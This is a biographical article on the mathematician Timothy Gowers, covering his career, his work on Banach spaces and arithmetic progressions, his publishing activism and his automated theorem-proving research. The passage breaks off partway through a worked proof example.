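# Timothy Gowers: from Banach spaces and the Fields Medal to AI for mathematics

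## Education, posts and public role

Sir William Timothy Gowers (born 20 November 1963) is a British mathematician. He won the Fields Medal in 1998, spent 22 years as Rouse Ball Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, and has held the chair of combinatorics at the Collège de France in Paris since 2020. He first became known for his work on the theory of Banach spaces, moved towards additive combinatorics in the 1990s, and later took up automated theorem proving. In 2026, when large language models were doing more and more research mathematics, he wrote several essays on what that means for the subject.

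A Banach space is a vector space, a collection of objects that can be added together or stretched, with a notion of length and no missing limit points. This means that if a sequence of members closes in on a limit, the limit is also in the space. Length can be defined in different ways. In Numberphile's *Fame and Admiration* (2019), a podcast interview, Gowers explained this with the streets of Manhattan. A corner three blocks east and four blocks north is five blocks away in a straight line, but a pedestrian has to walk seven, and both numbers are sensible distances. The points within distance one of the centre form a disc under the first definition and a diamond under the second. Because such shapes never have dents, mathematicians speak of the "geometry" of Banach spaces. The spaces Gowers studied mostly have infinitely many dimensions, which makes them much harder to picture.

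Combinatorics is the study of ways to count and arrange the elements of a set. Additive combinatorics is the branch concerned with which patterns a set of whole numbers must contain when one adds or compares its members. The most important pattern in Gowers's work is the arithmetic progression, a list of evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 8, 11, 14.

Automated theorem proving means using a computer to find proofs. Checking an existing proof is a separate task, for which mathematicians use a proof assistant, software such as Lean that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A large language model (LLM), like the ones behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text. LLMs can now produce research-level proofs, although their design isn't based on a theory of how mathematicians think.

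### Cambridge and Bollobás

Gowers competed for Britain at the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students, held that year in Washington. According to the official results, *22nd IMO 1981*, he won a gold medal with a perfect score of 42, as did 25 of the other 184 contestants. Gowers has played down the score, telling Numberphile that a lot of countries were new that year and that he thinks the setters made the questions a bit easier. But he had assumed that an academic career was beyond him, and the Olympiad was the first more or less objective sign that it might not be.

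He went on to Trinity College, Cambridge, where his director of studies (the person who oversees an undergraduate's work in a subject) was the combinatorialist Béla Bollobás. In a 1999 interview for the newsletter of the European Mathematical Society, the mathematician Tom Körner suggested that Gowers's undergraduate career had been excellent but not outstanding, and Gowers called that a fair summary. He found his field in Part III, the fourth year of the Cambridge mathematics course, where he most enjoyed Bollobás's lectures on the geometry of Banach spaces.

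Part of the attraction was Bollobás himself, whom Gowers remembers as charismatic and brilliant. His friend Imre Leader, who had won a silver medal on the same Olympiad team, was already a student of Bollobás and clearly enjoying it. Gowers was also impatient. After the huge amount of learning in Part III, he wanted to stop and solve any problem that nobody had solved before. A beginner in algebraic number theory, the field behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, has to master a great deal of theory before doing serious research, whereas a combinatorialist can start on a problem straight away and learn tools as needed.

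Gowers's choice of supervisor shaped his later work, because Bollobás was working in both combinatorics and Banach spaces at the time. Gowers went on to use combinatorial arguments to work on problems about Banach spaces, and he received the Fields Medal for much of this work. By his own description, he began as a combinatorially flavoured analyst and became an analytically flavoured combinatorialist. He doesn't claim to have planned this, and told Körner that he'd had little idea what research in different areas would be like and that he was lucky.

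### Posts from 1989 to 2026

*William Timothy Gowers*, a University of St Andrews biography by J. J. O'Connor and E. F. Robertson, gives the fullest chronology of Gowers's early career. Trinity made him a research fellow in 1989, and he completed his doctorate under Bollobás in 1990 with a thesis called *Symmetric Structures in Banach Spaces*. He has said that such a fellowship more or less guarantees an academic career to anyone who does some work during it. He kept the fellowship until 1993, although University College London hired him as a lecturer in 1991. He commuted from Cambridge, and he credits the train journeys with at least one breakthrough.

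Published accounts disagree about when he left London. Academia Europaea's *Sir William Timothy Gowers*, a curriculum vitae on the academy's website, lists him as Reader (a rank just below professor) at University College from 1994 to 1998, but also as a lecturer at Cambridge from 1995. The American Mathematical Society's *1998 Fields Medalist William Timothy Gowers*, written around the time of the medal, dates his departure to the end of 1995, and both the St Andrews biographers and the Collège de France (2020) date his return to Cambridge to that year. He was therefore almost certainly in London from 1991 to 1995, and 1998 looks like a slip.

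Sources differ slightly on when Gowers was a visiting professor at Princeton. Academia Europaea's curriculum vitae for him gives 2001 to 2002, but its membership profile, *Timothy Gowers*, and the Collège de France both give 2000 to 2002, so the longer stay is better supported.

Gowers took up the Rouse Ball chair in October 1998, at 34. He recalls that John Coates, his head of department, urged him to apply well before he himself would have thought it reasonable. He held the chair until he moved to the Collège de France in 2020, and from 2009 he was also a Royal Society Research Professor.

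The Collège de France awards no degrees, and its lectures are open to everyone. Its chairs change subject when their holders change, and it had none in combinatorics before Gowers. A presidential decree of 18 May 2020 appointed him, and he gave his inaugural lecture on 21 January 2021, according to the press pack of the Collège de France (2021). His teaching there has stayed close to his research. The Collège de France's programme for autumn 2025, *Entropie et combinatoire additive* (2025), includes two lectures on the proof of Marton's conjecture, which Gowers proved with Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao. The conjecture concerns sets that grow only a little when their elements are added together.

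In 2026, Gowers's main position is the Paris chair, according to his Cambridge home page, *Timothy Gowers*. He writes there that he still lives in Cambridge, where he has a part-time post, usually lectures one Part III course a year and supervises research students. The University of Cambridge lists him as Professor of Mathematics, with papers from 2026. The Collège de France still named him as holder of the combinatorics chair in a calendar entry for 1 September 2026, though the entry is titled "no lectures this year". The Royal Society's *Sir Timothy Gowers FRS* still gives the research professorship as his position, along with a fellowship at Trinity, but Gowers does not mention the professorship on his own page, and the Society's entry is probably out of date.

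His former doctoral students include Ben Green, David Conlon and Tom Sanders, all of whom became well-known combinatorialists. Green later worked with him on Marton's conjecture. Several of his more recent students, including Anshula Gandhi and Bhavik Mehta, are listed on *People*, the membership page of his theorem-proving group.

### The Fields Medal

The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal, one of the most prestigious prizes in mathematics, every four years to mathematicians no older than about forty. Plus' *The Fields Medals 2026* (2026) explains that it recognises both completed work and the promise of more. In the 1998 citation, the judges credited Gowers with bringing together functional analysis, which includes the study of Banach spaces, and combinatorics, two areas that seem to have little in common, and with settling several of Stefan Banach's questions. They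 also mentioned his new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, a result about arithmetic progressions.

In *The Work of William Timothy Gowers*, his address on the Fields Medal at the Berlin congress, Bollobás said that progress on the main problems about Banach spaces had been very slow for over half a century, and that Gowers had done more than anybody to change that. Bollobás was Gowers's former supervisor and so not a neutral judge, but the London Mathematical Society had said much the same in 1995, when it gave Gowers a Junior Whitehead Prize for work that had made the subject "look completely different".

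The Royal Society elected Gowers a fellow in 1999. He was knighted for services to mathematics in 2012, and in 2016 he won the Royal Society's Sylvester Medal and the London Mathematical Society's De Morgan Medal.

In the 2019 interview, Gowers mentioned a study which found that Fields medallists went on to publish less than strong candidates who had missed out. One suggested reason is that medallists no longer have to struggle for recognition, so they take up other projects. Gowers thought this was a little true of him, and gave as examples editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics* and working on automated theorem proving. He now leads a group in Cambridge on automated theorem proving, though he wrote in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (September 2026) that LLMs had removed one of the main motives for its work.

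### Books, blog and journals

He was already writing for people outside the field. *Mathematics: A Very Short Introduction* (2002) is for readers who are comfortable with school mathematics and curious about how the subject changes at university. The *Companion* (2008) is a reference work of more than a thousand pages, with 133 contributors. Gowers wrote part of it and edited it with the historian June Barrow-Green and his old friend Leader. He reckons that it took half his working time for about five years, and admits that his research suffered.

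Gowers calls the longer articles "prequels" to textbooks. Ten pages are too few to summarise a subject like algebraic geometry, so the articles offer what a newcomer might want to read first, explaining why people learn the concepts that a lecturer takes for granted. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, called the book "an extraordinarily broad and surprisingly accessible reference work" in his review, and the Mathematical Association of America gave it the Euler Book Prize in 2011. Gowers now thinks he would leave out many of the shorter entries if he were starting again, because Wikipedia serves that purpose.

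Before he had a blog, Gowers posted informal essays on his university web page. In some of them he tried to show how anybody with a few basic mathematical instincts might have discovered a well-known proof, in the spirit of George Pólya, who wrote about how people solve problems. He later wanted computers to help him answer a very similar question. Some of the essays moved to *Gowers's Weblog*, which he began in 2007. He has also used the blog to organise other mathematicians. In 2009 he asked readers to help him prove a theorem in public, which became the Polymath project, and in 2012 he called for a boycott of Elsevier, one of the largest commercial publishers of academic journals.

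The Elsevier post led to a petition, the Cost of Knowledge, whose signatories pledged to stop supporting the company's journals. Mathematicians had complained for years that they wrote and refereed papers without pay and that their libraries then paid heavily for access to them. In *The Guardian*, the journalist Alok Jha credited Gowers with starting an "academic spring".

After the boycott began, Gowers helped build an alternative place to publish, *Discrete Analysis*, which published its first paper in early 2016. It is an overlay journal, meaning that it does not host its papers. Authors put them on arXiv, the free online archive where most mathematicians already post their work, and the journal handles the refereeing and links to the papers it accepts. Authors format their own papers with a file that two colleagues supplied, so the journal has few expenses. Gowers puts the cost per article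 at orders of magnitude below that of the big commercial publishers. A small grant covers it, and neither authors nor readers pay.

One aim was to show that a respected journal could run this cheaply. Gowers and his colleagues also wanted a natural place for good papers in additive combinatorics, which until then had no obvious specialist journal. Each article has an editorial introduction for readers outside its core audience, so that people who only browse the site can still follow developments in the field. In 2018 Gowers helped launch a second journal on the same model, *Advances in Combinatorics*.

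## The mathematics that won the Fields Medal

Gowers won the medal for work on Banach spaces and on arithmetic progressions. In both areas he studied how much order a very large object must contain. Mathematicians had hoped that every infinite-dimensional Banach space would contain a well-behaved part, but Gowers showed that some do not. Endre Szemerédi had proved in 1975 that any large enough set of whole numbers of a given density contains arithmetic progressions of a given length, and Gowers found far better estimates of how large the set must be.

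### A space with no good coordinates

Three numbers are enough to fix a point in ordinary space. In a Banach space with infinitely many dimensions, the nearest equivalent is a Schauder basis, a sequence of vectors $e_1, e_2, e_3, \dots$ such that every vector in the space is a convergent sum $a_1e_1 + a_2e_2 + \dots$ in exactly one way. Infinite sums can be fragile, however. The series $1 - \frac12 + \frac13 - \frac14 + \dots$ settles down to about 0.69, but if every minus sign becomes a plus it grows without limit. A basis is unconditional if nothing of this kind can happen. More exactly, there has to be a constant $C$ such that

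$$\Big\|\sum \epsilon_n a_n e_n\Big\| \le C\,\Big\|\sum a_n e_n\Big\|$$

for every choice of signs $\epsilon_n = \pm 1$, where the double bars stand for length. Changing the signs of the coordinates then never makes a vector more than $C$ times longer.

Per Enflo proved in 1973 that some spaces have no basis. Every space does contain an infinite-dimensional subspace (a smaller space inside it) that has a basis, but it remained open whether every space also contains one with an unconditional basis. In *The unconditional basic sequence problem*, Gowers and Bernard Maurey trace the question to 1958 and show that the answer is no. Gowers found his counterexample in the summer of 1991, and Maurey independently found one shortly afterwards. Their examples were almost identical, so they published together in 1993.

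They keep the vectors and change the definition of length. They start from a space built by Thomas Schlumprecht, which contains infinitely many families $A_1, A_2, \dots$ of vectors of length one. Every infinite-dimensional subspace contains members of every family. Each family has its own set of functionals, which are linear functions that turn a vector into a number. For any vector in a family, one of that family's functionals has a value close to 1, while the functionals of all the other families have values close to 0.

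The next step uses a code that assigns a different whole number to each finite sequence of functionals. The code determines which chains of $r$ functionals are allowed. The first functional in a chain comes from the first family, and each later one comes from the family whose number the code assigns to the functionals before it. The sum of the functionals in such a chain is called a "special" functional. The new length of a vector is the larger of its old length and $r$ times the largest absolute value that any special functional takes on it.

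Given any infinite sequence of vectors that might be unconditional, one can combine its members into vectors $z_1, \dots, z_r$ that follow a single chain, because the families turn up everywhere. The special functional for this chain is nearly 1 on each of these vectors, so the new length of $z_1 + \dots + z_r$ is at least $r(r-1)$. If the signs alternate instead, the values along the chain cancel. Other chains can't make up the loss because the code never repeats. Any other chain agrees with this one for some steps and then switches to different families, whose functionals are close to 0 on the remaining vectors. Gowers and Maurey show that the alternating sum has length less than $4r$. Changing signs therefore alters the length by a factor of more than $(r-1)/4$, and $r$ can be arbitrarily large.

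For any $C$, this argument produces a space in which no sequence is unconditional with constant $C$. To rule out every $C$ in a single space, they included special functionals of many lengths in an inductive definition of the norm.

### Spaces that don't split

When the mathematician W. B. Johnson read the preprints, he noticed that the Gowers–Maurey space had a much stronger property, called hereditary indecomposability. Neither the space nor any of its infinite-dimensional subspaces can be split into two infinite-dimensional parts so that each vector is the sum of one vector from each part and the two pieces vary continuously with the vector. Many infinite-dimensional spaces do split this way. If a space has an unconditional basis, for example, the even-numbered basis vectors generate one part and the odd-numbered ones generate the other.

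In his Berlin address, Bollobás gave an equivalent description that shows how odd such a space is. Two distinct lines through a point meet at a nonzero angle, but in a hereditarily indecomposable space, any two infinite-dimensional subspaces contain unit vectors, one from each, that are as close together as one likes, even if the subspaces share only the zero vector.

The space also has very few bounded linear maps to itself. If its coordinates are complex numbers, every such map is a multiple of the identity plus a strictly singular map, which shrinks some vectors in every infinite-dimensional subspace by arbitrarily large factors.

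Banach asked whether every infinite-dimensional space is isomorphic to its hyperplanes, the subspaces with one dimension fewer. Two spaces are isomorphic if some linear matching between them changes lengths by no more than a fixed factor. In a familiar space of infinite sequences, shifting every entry one place to the right and putting a zero in front matches the whole space with the hyperplane of sequences that start with zero. Gowers modified the construction to get the first counterexample, and his modified space even has an unconditional basis. He and Maurey then realised that their original space was a counterexample too, because a hereditarily indecomposable space is not isomorphic to any proper subspace of itself.

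The Schröder–Bernstein problem is named after a theorem which says that two sets have the same size if each can be paired one-to-one with a part of the other. The analogous question for Banach spaces is whether two spaces must be isomorphic if each is isomorphic to one part of a splitting of the other. Gowers found the first counterexample, and he and Maurey later constructed stranger ones. In one of them, a space $Z$ is isomorphic to four copies of itself, $Z^4$, but not to two or three. Let $X = Z$ and $Y = Z^2$, so that $Y$ is two copies of $X$. Two copies of $Y$ make $Z^4$, which is isomorphic to $X$. Each space is therefore isomorphic to two copies of the other, but $X$ and $Y$ are not isomorphic because $Z$ is not isomorphic to $Z^2$.

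### The dichotomy theorem

Unlike these counterexamples, Gowers's dichotomy theorem is a positive result about all infinite-dimensional Banach spaces. Every such space has an infinite-dimensional subspace that either has an unconditional basis or is hereditarily indecomposable. No subspace can have both properties, because a space with an unconditional basis can be split in many ways. So if no infinite-dimensional subspace of a Banach space has an unconditional basis, the space must contain a hereditarily indecomposable subspace, the kind of pathological space found in 1991.

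*An infinite Ramsey theorem and some Banach-space dichotomies* sets out Gowers's full proof, which uses a game. The game starts with a collection of finite sequences of vectors, which are coloured blue. On each move the first player names an infinite-dimensional subspace, and the second player picks a vector from it. The second player wins if the vectors picked so far ever form a blue sequence. Gowers proved that, whatever the colouring, there is a subspace that either contains no blue sequences or in which the second player can always win, as long as tiny errors in the vectors don't count. Results like this, which show that a large enough structure must contain a part where the colouring is orderly, belong to Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics.

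To get the dichotomy, colour a sequence blue if its sum is more than $C$ times as long as the same sum with alternating signs. Suppose that no subspace has an unconditional basis. Then every subspace contains blue sequences, so the second player must be able to win in some subspace $W$. If the first player alternates between two subspaces $Y$ and $Z$ of $W$, the winning sequence has its odd terms in $Y$ and its even terms in $Z$. Let $y$ be the sum of the odd terms and $z$ the sum of the even terms. Because the sequence is blue, $y + z$ is more than $C$ times as long as $y - z$, so for large $C$ the vectors $y$ and $z$ are almost equal. This works for every choice of $Y$ and $Z$, so no two subspaces of $W$ are properly separated. With some extra care to deal with all values of $C$ at once, this shows that $W$ is hereditarily indecomposable.

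Gowers used this theorem to solve a problem from Banach's 1932 book. A space is called homogeneous if it is isomorphic to all its infinite-dimensional subspaces. Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of ordinary Euclidean space, has this property, and Banach asked whether any other space does. Ryszard Komorowski and Nicole Tomczak-Jaegermann had shown that a homogeneous space with an unconditional basis must be isomorphic to Hilbert space. That left homogeneous spaces with no unconditional basis. By the dichotomy, such a space would have a hereditarily indecomposable subspace. Since the space is homogeneous, it would be isomorphic to that subspace and therefore hereditarily indecomposable itself. But a hereditarily indecomposable space is not isomorphic to any of its proper subspaces, which contradicts homogeneity. Hilbert space is therefore the only example. Gowers remarks that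 "most of the proof appears to have little to do with the problem".

The combinatorial side of the argument is enough on its own to prove the theorem. Frankiewicz and Kusiński (2021), in *A simple, combinatorial proof of Gowers Dichotomy for Banach Spaces*, derived it from existing methods in infinite Ramsey theory.

### Szemerédi's theorem and the regularity lemma

Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured in 1936 that any reasonably dense set of whole numbers contains long arithmetic progressions. Klaus Roth proved this for progressions of length three in 1953, and Szemerédi proved it in general. By Szemerédi's theorem, for every length $k$ and every density $\delta > 0$ there is a number $N$ such that every subset of $\{1, \dots, N\}$ with at least $\delta N$ members contains an arithmetic progression of length $k$. Hillel Furstenberg gave a second proof in 1977. In his lecture at the 1998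 congress, *Fourier Analysis and Szemerédi's Theorem*, Gowers pointed out that both proofs give at best very weak information about how large $N$ has to be.

Szemerédi's own proof uses his regularity lemma, which concerns graphs (networks of points with lines joining some of them). He showed that the points of any graph can be divided into a limited number of groups so that, between most pairs of groups, the lines are spread about as evenly as in a random graph. But the best known upper limit on the number of groups was enormous. It was a tower of twos with height proportional to $\epsilon^{-5}$, where $\epsilon$ measures the unevenness allowed. A tower of height four is $2^{2^{2^2}}$, or 65,536, and a tower of height five already has nearly 20,000 digits.

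Gowers showed that the lemma sometimes needs a tower-sized number of groups, although it is fairly easy to prove and Bollobás said it had been reasonable to expect a much smaller number. Using careful random choices, he built graphs for which the number of groups has to be at least a tower whose height grows like $(1/\delta)^{1/16}$, where $\delta$ is the smallest fraction of a group on which the lines must look evenly spread. This tower is far shorter than the one in the upper limit, but it is still so large that anyone who wanted good bounds in Szemerédi's theorem would have to do without the lemma.

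### Why four is harder than three

Roth's proof for length three uses Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into regular waves. For convenience, the numbers wrap around at $N$, like the hours on a clock. Let $A$ be a set of density $\delta$, and let $f(x)$ be $1 - \delta$ if $x$ is in $A$ and $-\delta$ if it isn't, so that $f$ averages zero. If $f$ doesn't resemble any wave, then $A$ contains about as many three-term progressions as a random set of the same density.

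Gowers found a way to measure this resemblance without mentioning waves. His $U^2$ norm is

$$\|f\|_{U^2}^4 = \mathbb{E}_{x,a,b}\; f(x)\,\overline{f(x+a)}\;\overline{f(x+b)}\,f(x+a+b),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all $x$, $a$ and $b$, and the bars (complex conjugates) make no difference when $f$ is real. The four points are the corners of a parallelogram. If the values of $f$ are random, the products mostly cancel and the average is close to zero. If $f$ is a pure wave, every product is exactly 1. The norm is in fact the same thing as the sum of the fourth powers of the sizes of the Fourier coefficients, so at this level it is another way of writing down what Roth used.

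The advantage of this formula is that it extends to higher norms. The $U^3$ norm uses the product of the values of $f$ at the eight corners of a box, $x$, $x+a$, $x+b$, $x+c$, $x+a+b$ and so on, and the $U^s$ norm uses $2^s$ corners. Each norm can also be built from the one before. Multiplying $f(x)$ by the conjugate of $f(x+h)$, taking the $U^s$ norm of the result, and averaging its $2^s$-th power over $h$ gives the $2^{s+1}$-th power of the $U^{s+1}$ norm. As *Another proof of the $U^4(\mathbf{F}_p^n)$-inverse theorem* (2026) explains, Gowers showed that the $U^s$ norm controls the number of progressions with $s + 1$ terms, so $U^2$ is needed for length three and $U^3$ for length four.

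One can see why ordinary Fourier analysis fails at length four from the identity

$$x^2 - 3(x+d)^2 + 3(x+2d)^2 - (x+3d)^2 = 0.$$

For the progression 5, 8, 11, 14 the identity gives $25 - 192 + 363 - 196 = 0$. Let $N$ be a large prime, and let $A$ be the set of all $x$ for which $x^2$, after wrapping around, is within $N/1000$ of zero. About one number in 500 belongs to $A$. The squares are so irregular that $A$ doesn't resemble any wave, so it looks random by Roth's test. But suppose the first three terms of a progression are in $A$. By the identity, the square of the fourth term is within $7N/1000$ of zero, since $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$. The fourth term is therefore in $A$ about three times in ten, compared with once in 500 for a random set. So $A$ has far more four-term progressions than a random set would, and the $U^2$ norm doesn't detect this. The $U^3$ norm does, because the products over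 eight corners cancel quadratic patterns just as the products over four corners cancel linear ones.

### The density increment

Gowers's proof follows Roth's in outline. The set $A$ has density $\delta$, and the aim is to find a progression of length $k$ in it. If the $U^{k-1}$ norm of $f$ is small, $A$ contains roughly as many such progressions as a random set, and so contains at least one. If the norm is large, $f$ must follow some pattern. Gowers then divides $\{1, \dots, N\}$ into shorter progressions on which the pattern hardly changes, and on at least one of them $A$ is noticeably denser than $\delta$. He relabels the terms of that progression as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and repeats the argument with the denser set. Any progression in the relabelled set corresponds to a progression in the original.

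This can't go on for ever, because no density exceeds 1. Raghavan (2026), in *Improved Bounds for 3-Progressions*, gives an example in a simplified setting where vectors over a finite field replace the whole numbers. There each round multiplies the density by at least $33/32$, so a set that starts at a density of one in a thousand can go through at most 224 rounds. But every round also leaves a smaller space to work in, and the quality of the final bound depends on how much the space shrinks.

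For length four, the hard part is finding the pattern. When the $U^3$ norm is large, the product $f(x)f(x+h)$ resembles a wave for many differences $h$, with a frequency that depends on $h$. A truly quadratic pattern would make this frequency proportional to $h$, since $(x+h)^2 - x^2 = 2hx + h^2$. Gowers showed that the frequencies preserve additive relations between differences much more often than they would by chance. He then applied Gregory Freiman's theorem that if $A + A$, the set of all sums of two members of $A$, is not much larger than $A$, then $A$ lies close to a generalised arithmetic progression, a kind of grid with several step sizes. Gowers deduced that the frequency is nearly linear on a substantial piece of the set of differences, and he used Hermann Weyl's inequality to cut the resulting quadratic pattern into progressions.

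When he won the medal, he had carried this through for length four, with $N$ at most $\exp\exp\exp((1/\delta)^C)$ for some constant $C$. In his congress lecture he predicted that the method would "probably" work for every length. He confirmed this in a 2001 paper of more than a hundred pages, proving that a subset of $\{1, \dots, N\}$ with no progression of length $k$ has at most about $N/(\log\log N)^{c}$ members, where $c$ is a small positive number that depends on $k$. Written as a bound on $N$ in terms of $\delta$, this has one exponential fewer than the 1998 result. The maximum size it allows is still only modestly below $N$ for any number one could write down, as $\log\log N$ is only about 5.4 when $N$ is $10^{100}$.

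### Marton's conjecture

Freiman's theorem was a bottleneck in this argument, because the known versions gave weak bounds when $A + A$ was even moderately larger than $A$. Katalin Marton had made a conjecture about a simpler setting, in which the members of $A$ are strings of $n$ binary digits, added without carrying. She proposed that if $A + A$ has at most $K$ times as many members as $A$, then $A$ can be covered by shifted copies of a single subgroup no larger than $A$, with the number of copies growing only like a fixed power of $K$.

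Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao proved this in November 2023, with $2K^{12}$ copies. They replaced the set with random variables and used entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, to measure growth under addition. If the variables don't already come from a subgroup, one can construct new ones that grow less, and repeating this eventually leaves only a subgroup. As in the density increment, each step improves a quantity that has a fixed limit. Tao then started a project with Yaël Dillies and Bhavik Mehta to check the proof in Lean, and they finished it with a group of volunteers less than a month after the paper appeared.

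The result also gave much better bounds for the pattern-finding step at $U^3$ in finite vector spaces. Such bounds are harder to get for the higher norms. *A quasipolynomial inverse theorem for the $\mathsf{U}^k(\mathbb{F}_p^n)$ norm in the high characteristic* (September 2026) gives bounds that are nearly as good for every norm, provided the prime $p$ is large enough.

### Progressions since Gowers

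The largest improvements in bounds on progression-free sets came first for three-term progressions. In 2023 the computer scientists Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka proved that a subset of $\{1,\dots,N\}$ with no three-term progression has at most about $N\exp(-(\log N)^{1/12})$ members. The previous best bound, $N$ divided by $\log N$ raised to a power slightly above 1, was much larger. Meka said in Quanta Magazine's *Surprise Computer Science Proof Stuns Mathematicians* (2023) that "some structure" would appear in the set "no matter how you chose the set". Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask soon improved the exponent from $1/12$ to $1/9$, and in March 2026 Raghavan raised it essentially to $1/6$. The exponent cannot exceed $1/2$, because in 1946 Felix Behrend constructed progression-free sets of about the size that exponent gives.

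For general $k$, Gowers's 2001 bound stood for more than twenty years. James Leng, Ashwin Sah and Mehtaab Sawhney then replaced its $(\log\log N)^{c}$ with $\exp((\log\log N)^{c})$, according to the website Erdős Problems. This large improvement is still too weak to prove Erdős's best-known conjecture on the subject, that a set of whole numbers contains arbitrarily long progressions whenever the sum of the reciprocals of its members is infinite. Bollobás said in 1998 that Gowers's method might one day lead to a proof. Gowers spent many hours on the problem, and he told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that many people regarded it as "Erdős' number-one problem" (*Landmark Math Proof Clears Hurdle in Top Erdős Conjecture*).

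An AI system was the first to prove Erdős's conjecture. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, lists a group of papers under the title "Erdős's reciprocal-sum conjecture and quasipolynomial Szemerédi bounds". A quasipolynomial bound has the form $N\exp(-(\log N)^{c})$, which Kelley and Meka found for progressions of length three, and a bound of this form for every length is more than enough to prove Erdős's conjecture. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. They counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another fourteen.

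## Programs that look for proofs as people do

About ten years before Gowers began designing a program to find proofs, he predicted that computers would help to find them. In 1999 he spoke at a conference in Tel Aviv on the future of mathematics, and his essay "Rough structure and classification" appeared with the proceedings in 2000. Most of the essay is about combinatorics, but he begins with computers. On his University of Cambridge page, he summarizes that part as a belief that computers would "before too long" do much more to help mathematicians find proofs, and might even find proofs themselves.

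The passage on computers, titled "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?", includes an imagined conversation between a mathematician and a computer, set two to three decades ahead. The computer is very helpful although, as Gowers pointed out, it does nothing "particularly clever". Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, finds the conversation "eerily similar" to those mathematicians now have with chatbots. Gowers was about right on the date but less accurate about how computers would reach this point, because he long believed that they could do at least the easy parts of mathematics without a major advance in AI, and the chatbots were a major advance.

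### Polymath

To make a computer find proofs as people do, one has to know how people find them, and published papers mostly leave that out. The Polymath project produced an unusually full record of people looking for a proof. In January 2009 Gowers asked on his blog whether strangers could solve a hard problem together by posting comments in public, where, as Scientific American put it, the whole world would see the creative process.

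Large collaborations already existed for work that splits into many separate tasks, such as searching for big prime numbers on thousands of home computers. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes Gowers's question about problems that don't split up this way. Gowers and Nielsen described the Polymath project's blogs and wiki as a "collective short-term working memory" in a *Nature* article excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009).

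The first target was a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns sets of words of a given length, such as those made from the digits 1, 2 and 3. Replacing x in the template 1x3x2 with each digit in turn gives 11312, 12322 and 13332. Three words formed from a template in this way are called a combinatorial line. According to the theorem, for any fixed proportion, however small, every set containing at least that proportion of the words must contain a whole line if the words are long enough. The same holds for larger alphabets. Read as ordinary numbers, the three words in the example form an arithmetic progression with steps of 1010, which gives some idea of why the theorem implies Szemerédi's theorem.

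Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, but the participants wanted a combinatorial proof. Barany (2010) reports in *But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions* that they had one in six weeks, which surprised even the most optimistic of them. Nielsen writes in *Introduction to the Polymath Project* that the first stage of the project led to two papers.

### The 2013 program

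Gowers had wanted to write a theorem-proving program for years but knew he would never get round to it alone. His chance came when Mohan Ganesalingam became a research fellow at Trinity. Ganesalingam had come top of his year in mathematics at Cambridge, taken a master's degree in Anglo-Saxon, and then written a doctorate on the language of mathematics. They began in about 2010 and worked out the design on a private blog, which grew to more than a million words. They redesigned the program at least twice, typically because a rule that worked on all their examples led to "stupid" behaviour on a new one. Ganesalingam, who by then needed publications, insisted that they write the code, which took three weeks in early 2013.

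In *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), Ganesalingam and Gowers distinguish researchers in the field who copy human methods from those who use the speed of computers to run searches that no person could. The second group had the more famous success. In 1996, after eight days of computing, William McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that had been open for six decades. But Gowers pointed out in a lecture at Microsoft, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, that the best programs still failed on many problems that a fairly good undergraduate could solve.

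Ganesalingam and Gowers put themselves at the "extreme human end" and ruled out large searches and heavy calculations. Their main reason was that a hard problem leads to further problems, which lead to more, so the number of possibilities grows very quickly unless something limits it. People manage to limit it, and Ganesalingam and Gowers wanted to find out how.

They illustrated the point with an exercise about groups, which are collections whose members one can multiply and invert. Suppose a set $S$ in a group contains $xy^{-1}$ whenever it contains $x$ and $y$. The exercise is to show that if $b$ is in $S$, so is $b^{-1}$. A program that Raymond Reiter designed in the 1970s looked for $x$ and $y$ in $S$ with $xy^{-1} = b^{-1}$. It first tried $x = y = b$, found that this failed in a small example, and backtracked. A person would notice that $b$ is the only known member of $S$, so the only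 possible deduction is that $bb^{-1}$, the identity, is in $S$ too. Taking $x$ to be the identity and $y = b$ then finishes the proof. In general, if a fact looks essential and there is only one way to use it, one should do so straight away, even without seeing how it will help. The wrong guess made almost no difference to Reiter's program on such a small exercise, but Ganesalingam and Gowers expected such habits to matter on harder problems.

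They restricted the program to what they called routine problems, the ones a good mathematician solves easily without backtracking. This let them ban backtracking. The program stores a problem as lists of hypotheses, which it may assume, and targets, which it has to prove. It also has a small library of definitions and basic facts. There are 27 types of move in a fixed order, and at each stage the program uses the first one that applies.

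The program generally tries safe moves before risky ones. It first deletes statements that have served their purpose, then tidies up, for example by splitting a target "P and Q" into two targets. Next it makes deductions, working forwards from the hypotheses before backwards from the targets, and using pure logic before facts from the library. It leaves most expansions of definitions until later, because an expansion can prevent a shorter argument at a higher level. Suspension, which means reasoning about an object before choosing it, is near the bottom of the list, and two rules for substituting equal objects come last.

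### One proof, step by step

In a space with a distance $d$, a set is open if for every point $x$ in it there is a number $\delta > 0$ such that all points closer than $\delta$ to $x$ are also in the set. The program has to prove that if $A$ and $B$ are open, then so is $A \cap B$, the set of points they share.

1. The hypotheses are "$A$ is open" and "$B$ is open", and the target is "$A \cap B$ is open". No deduction is possible yet, so the program expands the target. It adds the hypothesis that $x$ is in $A \cap B$, and the target is now to find a $\delta > 0$ such that $y$ is in $A \cap B$ whenever $d(x,y) < \delta$.
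2. It splits the new hypothesis into "$x$ is in $A$" and "$x$ is in $B$".
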